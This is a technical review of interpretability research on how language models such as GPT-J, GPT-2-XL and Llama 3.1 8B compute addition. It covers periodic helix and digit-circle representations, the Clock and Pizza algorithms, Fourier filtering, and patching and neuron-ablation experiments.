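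The closest match is in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which studies neurons. The paper gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct every pair of operands from 0 to 99, with each problem phrased as an instruction. It identifies neurons for the sum's last digit, its tens digit and other remainders, including one neuron that distinguishes even sums from odd ones. These types of unit therefore don't depend on the "calc:" prompt or on a transcoder. But all three categories describe the sum, so the result doesn't show whether Llama has neurons that work like "_6 + _9".

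Transcoder features also matter for addition in open models. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied three open-source transcoders and found that removing the contributions of the features that closely match single neurons reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Arithmetic in images

The operands can also appear in an image. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which converts an image into 256 tokens and processes them along with the text. They traced simple additions shown as pictures, such as 1 + 2, and found features in the lower layers for numerals in a range, such as 0 to 5. They also report features for remainders, and visual features for the result, 3, in the middle layers. Other features respond to groups of three objects or to the part of a chart's axis near 3.

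These features resemble some of Haiku's, but it is unclear what they do. In the main text, Yang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the sum partly with visual features, but in the appendix they suggest that a group of features for mathematical operations computes it in "semantic space". They acknowledge that they find it hard to tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. They report interventions on other circuits but none on addition, and a model could easily have memorized a sum as small as 1 + 2.

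Counting gave a clearer negative result. The model answered five when shown a hand with six fingers. The researchers found no feature for six in the graph, only a path from visual features for a hand to the number five. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like.

### Subtraction, multiplication and longer numbers

Subtraction has no well-known counterpart to the addition graph. The best evidence is the neuron study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found heuristics for all four operations. Subtraction could in principle use the same design as addition. For 59 − 36, a table entry for 9 − 6 would give the last digit, 3, and an estimate near 23 would give the approximate size.

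The "3 × 9" multiplication feature comes from a single graph, and the feature that Zhao and colleagues switched off seems to affect when the model multiplies rather than how. A table of single-digit products would be enough for 3 × 9, but larger products require more exact information than sums do. If an estimate of the first operand is off by 1, the sum 36 + 59 shifts by 1, while the product 36 × 59 = 2,124 shifts by 59, far too much for the last digit to correct. A model that multiplies two-digit numbers in one step would need either much more exact estimates or a different method.

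Longer numbers raise a separate difficulty, because the answer no longer fits in one token and the model has to write the leading digits first. Suppose each token holds three digits. In 412,700 + 215,600 = 628,300, the first token of the answer is 628, not 627, because 700 + 600 exceeds 1,000. A rough estimate is enough to see this, but it can't distinguish 412,501 + 215,499, which is exactly 628,000, from 412,501 + 215,498, which is 627,999. If models handle long numbers with the same approximate features, they should get the leading digits wrong mostly on problems like the last two.

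## Numbers as helices and addition as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, the same 10,000 problems as in the operand plots, but without using sparse features. They argue that a model places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles, much as a clock hand at ten moves to one after three hours. The representation is called a helix because it also has a part that grows linearly with the number, and a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

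They examined GPT-J, which solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%). Most of the detailed results come from GPT-J, because its plain MLPs are easier to analyse than Llama's gated ones.

### Rotation in small transformers

The idea comes from small networks that do only modular addition, where counting restarts from 0 at a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs and generalized to the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

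From the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a few whole numbers $k$:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

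3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the values of $k$.

A single circle separates the answers badly. Its 113 points lie about 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. With several frequencies $k$, the cosines all reach 1 only at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

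Step 2 is the hard part, because it multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, since an attention weight multiplies whatever the head copies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the "Clock" and asked what a network does if its attention weights are constant. They found that such a network still puts numbers on circles but uses a different procedure, which they called the "Pizza". It adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

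$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa\\ \sin wa\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\cos wb\\ \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The result lies on a line at half the angle of the sum. The network can then get the answer using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. But two numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out and leave no direction to read. The logits therefore contain an extra factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is small for such pairs. For single circles in the network with constant attention, the formula with this factor explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

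Finding numbers on circles therefore doesn't show which procedure a model uses to add them. Researchers can also miss circles if they arrange the numbers in an unsuitable order. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found waves at every frequency and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$, so $2 \times 4 = 3^6 = 1$. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies are needed, and multiplication becomes rotation too.

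### Periodic features in pretrained models

Circles suit modular addition because it wraps around. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but Zhou, Fu and colleagues found similar structure in GPT-2-XL (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned the model on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260, until it solved 99.74% of held-out problems. Then they checked which numbers each layer's output promoted. Some outputs promoted numbers near the correct answer, and others promoted all numbers with the correct remainder for some divisor, such as all even numbers when the answer was even.

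A Fourier transform rewrites such a pattern as a sum of waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, while long waves represented the approximate size. To test whether the model needed them, Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The table gives the accuracy after each change:

| Filtered outputs | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
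|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the model's MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Without the short waves from attention, the answer was usually off by less than 6. Haiku's attribution graph shows the same division between size and last digit. Because Zhou and colleagues found this division in another model without using a transcoder, it is unlikely to be an artefact of sparse features. The roles of the attention and MLP layers are less certain, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the computation in GPT-J, which had not been fine-tuned for addition.

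GPT-2-XL's number embeddings already contain the short waves before any fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, the waves did not appear, and the model reached only 94.44% accuracy, with many answers off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when given fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. Pretrained embeddings seem to give a model much of what it needs for exact addition.

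### The helix formula and how to fit it

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the straight line and the circles in one formula. They describe the residual stream at the position of a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

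The nine values in $B(a)$ are the number $a$ and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix $C$ is the direction in the residual stream that holds one of these values. The sine for period 2 is always zero, so the "circle" for period 2 consists of two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

The researchers chose the periods by applying a Fourier transform to GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. The transform had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because that component was also large and because people write numbers in base 10, so the choice rests partly on an assumption. The peaks are also somewhat fragile, since the one at 2 appears with 360 numbers but not with 361. The main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

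The fit takes four steps:

1. Record the residual stream at the position of $a$ in the addition problems.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 100 directions in which it varies most.
3. Use linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict these 100 values from $B(a)$.
4. Convert the coefficients back to the full residual stream, which gives $C$.

The helix could fit the activations well even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether it does, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first operand, $a'+b$, and replaced the residual stream at that operand with the fitted vector for $a$. They then measured how much the logit of $a+b$ rose. The table compares the helix with four alternatives, using the best layer for each. The PCA and polynomial versions have as many components as the helix.

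| Task | Actual residual stream | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x$ in $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

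For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real residual stream. Leaving out the straight line reduces this only slightly, so almost all of the effect comes from the circles. The helix also works on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream impaired addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

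This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses information on these circles when it adds. The other rows show that the helix isn't a full account of how the model represents numbers. PCA does better for division, multiplication and solving $x-a=0$, although it has no periods built in.

### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
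2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the second stage comes from patching attention heads. Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven attend to the operands and write helices for $a$ and $b$, which later MLPs use. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, read from MLPs and pass the helix for $a+b$ directly to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help build the sum.

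The MLPs matter more than the heads, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of the MLPs' total effect. To separate the last two stages, the researchers compared each MLP's direct effect on the logits with its total effect, which includes what later layers do with its output. Up to layer 18, most of the effect is indirect, and a helix for $a+b$ fits the outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 onward, the fit gets worse and the direct effect grows. In some layers, the nine-component helix for $a+b$ restores the answer better than 27 PCA components do.

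They also examined single neurons. With about 1% of GPT-J's neurons active (4,587 of them) and the rest held at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. They fitted the input to each of these neurons, before its nonlinearity, with the formula

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

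where the values of $c$ set the strength of each term and the values of $d$ shift the waves. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance. In MLPs 14 to 18, the terms for $a$ and $b$ dominate, while later neurons depend more on $a+b$, as the proposed stages predict.

How the third stage works is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities in the Clock but could not isolate that computation. They found the operands' helices before the MLPs and the sum's helix after them, and the Pizza would also produce that pattern. GPT-J's plain MLPs make it a serious alternative, because the parallelogram constraint applies to their neurons. If the contributions from $a$ and $b$ are waves with period 10, such a neuron receives

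$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi b}{10} = 2\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{20}\,\cos\frac{2\pi(a-b)}{20}$$

which depends on the difference between the operands as well as on their sum. The layer has to combine many such neurons to remove the difference. "Clock" is therefore better established as a name for what goes into and comes out of these layers than for what happens inside them.

The case for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker still, because the helix describes its operands well but the helix for $a+b$ restores less of the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified method, or several methods at once, because of its gated MLPs. They note that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B have activation patterns unlike those they saw in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues later found circles for the sum in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with periods 20 and 50 as well as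 2, 5, 10 and 100.

### 36 + 59 on four circles

On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle $360° \times n/T$, and any full turns drop out. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 modulo 100 |

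Adding by rotation needs no separate step to carry the one. On the circle with period 100, each unit is a rotation of 3.6° and each ten is a rotation of 36°. The units digits 6 and 9 together give a rotation of 54°, the same as one ten and five units.

To get an answer from the angles, the model has to compare them with those of each candidate. In the simplest version, every period counts equally and the score of a candidate $n$ is

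$$S(n) = \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\frac{2\pi(95-n)}{T}$$

| Candidate | $T=2$ | $T=5$ | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 91 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

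Period 2 lowers the score of every number an odd distance from 95, such as 94. Period 5 most lowers the scores of numbers 2 or 3 away, such as 93, and period 10 those of numbers 4 to 6 away, such as 91 and 90. None of these three periods can separate 95 from other numbers ending in 5, such as 85 or 45. Only period 100 can, and it scores 95 just 0.19 higher than 85.

No period in the table separates 95 from 195, so the model needs the straight-line component or a wave with a longer period to tell them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's late-layer neurons promote numbers in a pattern with period 200, and suggest that these neurons distinguish answers below 100 from those above it.

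With perfect angles, period 100 would be enough to choose 95 over 94, but its scores for the two differ by only 0.002, so a slight error would change the answer. The shorter periods correct such errors. If the period-100 circle pointed to 92, like the "sum ~92" features in Haiku, 95 would still score highest, at 3.98, ahead of 85 at 3.90 and 92 at −1.12. A wrong answer would score highest only if the period-100 estimate were off by more than 5, the same limit as for Haiku's size features.

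When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that this error was no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10. They conclude that the model probably goes wrong when it turns the helix into an answer. Its logits tend to have a strong wave of period 10 and a slight slope in favour of smaller numbers, which would explain why wrong answers are often off by 10 and more often too low than too high.

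Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got an addition problem wrong in their tests, the answer was always off by a multiple of 10. They take this as a hint that these closed models use the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because a model with separate features for last digit and size would make the same kind of error.

### Why a straight line would be less accurate

A model could also place numbers along a line and add their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models use circles instead because a line would have to be extremely precise. The line they fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 explained 99.7% of the variation, but adding positions on it gave the right answer in less than 20% of the problems with answers below 100. GPT-J itself solved over 80% of these problems.

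A rough calculation shows why a fit that explains 99.7% of the variance performs so badly. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833. The unexplained 0.3% is a variance of 2.5, so a number is typically off by about 1.6. When two numbers have independent errors of that size, their sum is within half a unit of the correct answer only about 18% of the time.

Circles tolerate more error than a line. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the digit can still be identified with an error of up to 18°. On the period-100 circle, 18° is 5 units, which is accurate enough for the size estimate. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their test preliminary. It shows that the line in GPT-J is too noisy for exact addition, but training could perhaps have produced a more precise one.

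### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) reached a related description by looking at mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model were instead adding noisy positions on a number line, it should mostly miss by 1 or 2.

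They then trained linear probes to place each digit of a number on a separate circle with ten equally spaced points. On numbers up to 2,000 held out from training, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. Probes for most other bases were less than 20% accurate. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle recovered it less than 1% of the time.

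These digit circles are close to those of the helix. The units circle is the circle with period 10. The tens circle differs from the circle with period 100 because it puts all the numbers from 50 to 59 at one point, while the period-100 circle spreads them over an arc of 32.4°. A probe can't easily distinguish the two. If it places each digit at the middle of its arc, its error is at most 16.2°, and an error under 18° still gives the right digit. The high accuracy therefore fits either a true tens digit or a smooth circle.

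To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle by 180° in layer 3 while Llama processed "$x$ + 0 =". This should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, changing 375 to 325, for example. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close answer in about half. Chance would produce the exact answer in 0.1% of cases, so the circles do affect the output. Levy and Geva suggest that the other cases may result from additional representations of the number, or from information that the model had already passed on before layer 3.

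The four-circle scoring suggests one way additional representations could interfere. If the model holds 95 and only its period-10 circle turns, the period-2 circle still indicates an odd number. The intended answer, 90, then scores 1.95, while 91 and 99 score 3.09, so the result would be one away from a number ending in 0. This can't be the whole explanation, because turning the tens circle worked no better, even though it should leave the shorter periods in agreement.

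### Periodic structure that a model can't use

A peak in a Fourier transform is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, and reported the results as Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification.

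They trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text. For the last digit, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for reading the remainder but not sufficient. In their example, one coordinate of the embedding holds

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

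where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest of the number, so that 95 has $r=5$ and $m=9$. The size of $A$ determines the peak at period 10. If $B$ is small, numbers with the same last digit lie close together. If $B$ is large, they spread out and mix with the others, so that a linear classifier does little better than guess. The peak is the same in both cases.

The transformer apparently learns usable remainders partly from which words surround which numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the transformer kept its peaks but $\kappa$ fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers between passages, $\kappa$ for the last digit dropped from 85.4 to 28.8. $\kappa$ for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance throughout.

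Training on addition alone gives usable circles only in some cases. If each token holds three digits and the numbers are longer, each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. This is modular addition, and the models learned clear remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and what the models learned varied from run to run. This agrees with the missing waves in GPT-2-XL when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch. The number system matters as well, since a model trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

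The evidence for the helix includes patching experiments by Kantamneni and Tegmark as well as Fourier peaks. But a model can have a usable circle for each operand without having one for the sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that in a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a probe could read the last digits of the operands but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. In another version of the model, the probe could also read the sum's last digit in 84.8% of cases, but the model still failed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on.

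### Translating between circles and last-digit features

A feature such as "ends in 5" is either on or off, while a circle varies smoothly. Mathematically, the two are interchangeable. The condition that $n$ ends in 5 can be written as a sum of ten waves:

$$[\,n \text{ ends in } 5\,] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-5)}{10}$$

The left side is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All ten cosines are 1 when $n$ ends in 5, and they add up to 0 for any other last digit. The term for $k=0$ is a constant, and the terms for $k$ and $10-k$ are equal, so the remaining nine involve only five periods: 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

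The helix contains periods 10, 5 and 2 but not the other two. Keeping only the constant and these three periods gives

$$f(n) = \frac{1}{10}\left[1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{10} + 2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{2}\right]$$

| Last digit of $n$ | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(n)$ | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.1 | 0 |

Any threshold between 0.23 and 0.6 separates the value for 5 from all the others. Since $f(n)$ is a linear function of the coordinates on the helix's circles, a single transcoder feature can detect a given last digit exactly in one step. Adding period 2.5, which Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, widens the gap, with the target at 0.8 and the rest at most 0.2.

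On-off features can also produce a circular representation. Suppose a model has ten features, one for each last digit, and the feature for digit $r$ writes the point at $36° \times r$ on a circle. Only one feature is active at a time, so the output always lies on the circle with period 10. A plot of the residual stream would show a circle, even though an on-off feature wrote each point.

Even the lookup table has an equivalent in terms of rotation:

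$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{10} = \sum_{i=0}^{9}\sum_{j=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi(i+j)}{10}\,[\,a \text{ ends in } i\,]\,[\,b \text{ ends in } j\,]$$

The same holds for the sine. Each of the 100 products on the right is one table entry, such as "_6 + _9", which writes the point at 15 × 36° = 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn. "_7 + _8" writes the same point. A layer that contained only this table would take in two points on the circle and output the correctly rotated point.

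The equivalence covers only conditions on remainders, so a feature for numbers that start with 51, for instance, has no such short description in waves. The equivalence also doesn't show which units the model computes with. The helix for $a+b$ after GPT-J's MLPs could come from neurons that multiply waves, from neurons that add them as in the Pizza algorithm, or from something like a lookup table. A "_6 + _9" feature in a transcoder could likewise be a real unit of the model or one small piece of a rotation.

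## One addition layer of Llama 3.1 8B described by neurons, circles and transcoder features

In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP of layer 18 performs much of the computation that combines two operands into a sum. Feucht and colleagues located this step, found the sum represented on circles at that layer, and identified 28 neurons that help compute it. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features that perform the same computation. Together, the two studies show how a transcoder represents an addition mechanism whose important neurons are already known.

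### Locating the addition

Feucht and colleagues began with questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models place months and weekdays on circles, so Llama could answer by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February.

Llama's mistakes suggest that it uses the second method. It answered all of the months questions correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. If it were adding on a circle of months, going past December should be no harder than any other step.

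To find out where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that hold one variable, such as the starting month. It takes two prompts and replaces part of the original prompt's residual stream, $h_o$, with the corresponding part from the other prompt, $h_c$:

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

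The columns of $R$ are the chosen directions, and everything outside them stays the same. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April, and the other asks for six months after October. If the directions hold the starting month, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts $R$ so that the model gives such answers as often as possible.

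Feucht and colleagues trained $R$ separately for each task, variable and layer, both before and after the MLP. They measured how often the exchange produced the expected answer on 512 new pairs of prompts. The table shows the results at layer 18. For plain addition, the starting point is the first operand and the offset is the second.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
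|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the success rate for exchanging the starting month fell by about 80 points, while exchanging the result began to work. One would expect this if the MLP takes in the two inputs and outputs their sum.

DAS trains its directions to produce the desired answer, so it could find some that work when patched but that the model hardly uses. Four separately trained tasks gave the same layer, which is reassuring. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, because DAS could not cleanly separate the two operands even before the MLP. Earlier layers may already have partly combined them, and linear probes can read features of the sum from about layer 15.

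### Moving sums between tasks

If Llama answers questions about months by adding, its residual stream should represent 14 for both "6+8=" and "six months after August". Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between the two kinds of prompt, using the directions DAS had found for the prompts' results.

Patching the sum from "6+8=" into any months question should produce February. At layer 18, such patches gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. On the months task, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

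The researchers also patched in the other direction, putting the result of a month question into an addition prompt. For "six months after August", the expected answer was 14, since August is month 8. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

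This experiment also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching can show that it had computed 10 + 20 = 30. Patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of the months questions that the model answered incorrectly. The model therefore often adds correctly and then fails to turn a large sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it makes that conversion, but they found a circle for the resulting month at the final token, which appears only in layers 22 to 25.

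The answers that were 100 too high are the "+100 echo". After a patch from "six months after August", for example, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

The echo also follows from the geometry. All the periods found for sums at this layer divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, like 95 and 195 on the helix. The information about the hundreds may come from the unpatched part of the residual stream, which still belongs to the addition prompt. Just over half of the problems with operands from 1 to 100 have sums above 100.

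The numbering of weekdays is less clear. Patching gives the most consistent results if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the weekdays.

### Reading and turning the circles

Feucht and colleagues looked for the periods by training linear probes on addition problems. For each period $T$ up to 150, one probe predicted the cosine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ from the residual stream and another predicted the sine. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal for longer periods was strong but spread over many neighbouring values, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit a base-10 system.

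The same probes, trained only on addition, also produced circles on months, weekdays and hours. The periods remained 2, 5 and 10, with no sign of the period of 12 one might expect for months.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the model's position on the circles. To steer a prompt towards a new sum $n'$, they moved its point on each circle to

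$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the point's original distance from the centre and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The question "What is four months after March?" has the sum 7, so steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Averaged over all prompts, steering moved most of the probability to the intended answers, but only with $\alpha = 10$, which puts the points ten times as far from the centre as usual. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

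Steering shows that these directions can influence answers on tasks the probes weren't trained on, but not that the circles determine the answer at their normal size, since an activation pushed that far out may affect later layers in unusual ways. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the features at layer 18 may not fully override later computation.

### What fine-tuning does to the circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of the circles in another way, by improving the model at the months task. The original Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions with sums up to 96. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, on the questions with sums up to 24, which raised accuracy on the full set to 71.9%.

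Fine-tuning also sharpened the circles. A circle is sharp if all sums with the same remainder lie close to one point and those points match their positions on the ideal circle. At layer 18, the $R^2$ of the fit to ideal circles rose by 0.23 on average for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by only about 0.04 for other periods. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the existing base-10 representation, and did not replace it with a circle of twelve months.

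In a second version, Todd and colleagues trained an adapter without using the correct month as a target. They trained it only to move the model's internal representations of the starting month and the offset closer to ideal circles at layer 18, using periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This model reached 73.3%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the circles play a part in the calculation.

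However, the sharper circles alone do not account for the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's positions on the supervised circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most.

The patched circles represent the two inputs rather than the sum, so sharpening them can help only computations that haven't yet used them. But the success of the 16 directions shows that training to improve the circles also changed something useful outside them. The tenfold amplification needed for steering also suggests that the circles are incomplete. They describe an important part of the mechanism, but the model also depends on information that these probes don't capture.

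### Selecting the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons that write to the directions holding the sum. If $d$ is the direction a neuron writes and $R$ holds the DAS directions, the score

$$\omega = \frac{\|R^{\top}d\|}{\|d\|}$$

is 1 when the neuron writes only within those directions and 0 when it writes entirely outside them. For addition, DAS used 16 directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would typically score about $\sqrt{16/4096} = 0.06$.

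The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by looking at the distribution of scores, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons exceeded it. They repeated the selection with the directions for the other tasks and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

To test the selection, the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero and, separately, all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table gives the accuracy on each task, limited to offsets of one full cycle for months, weekdays and hours.

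| Task | Original model | 28 neurons removed | All others in the layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
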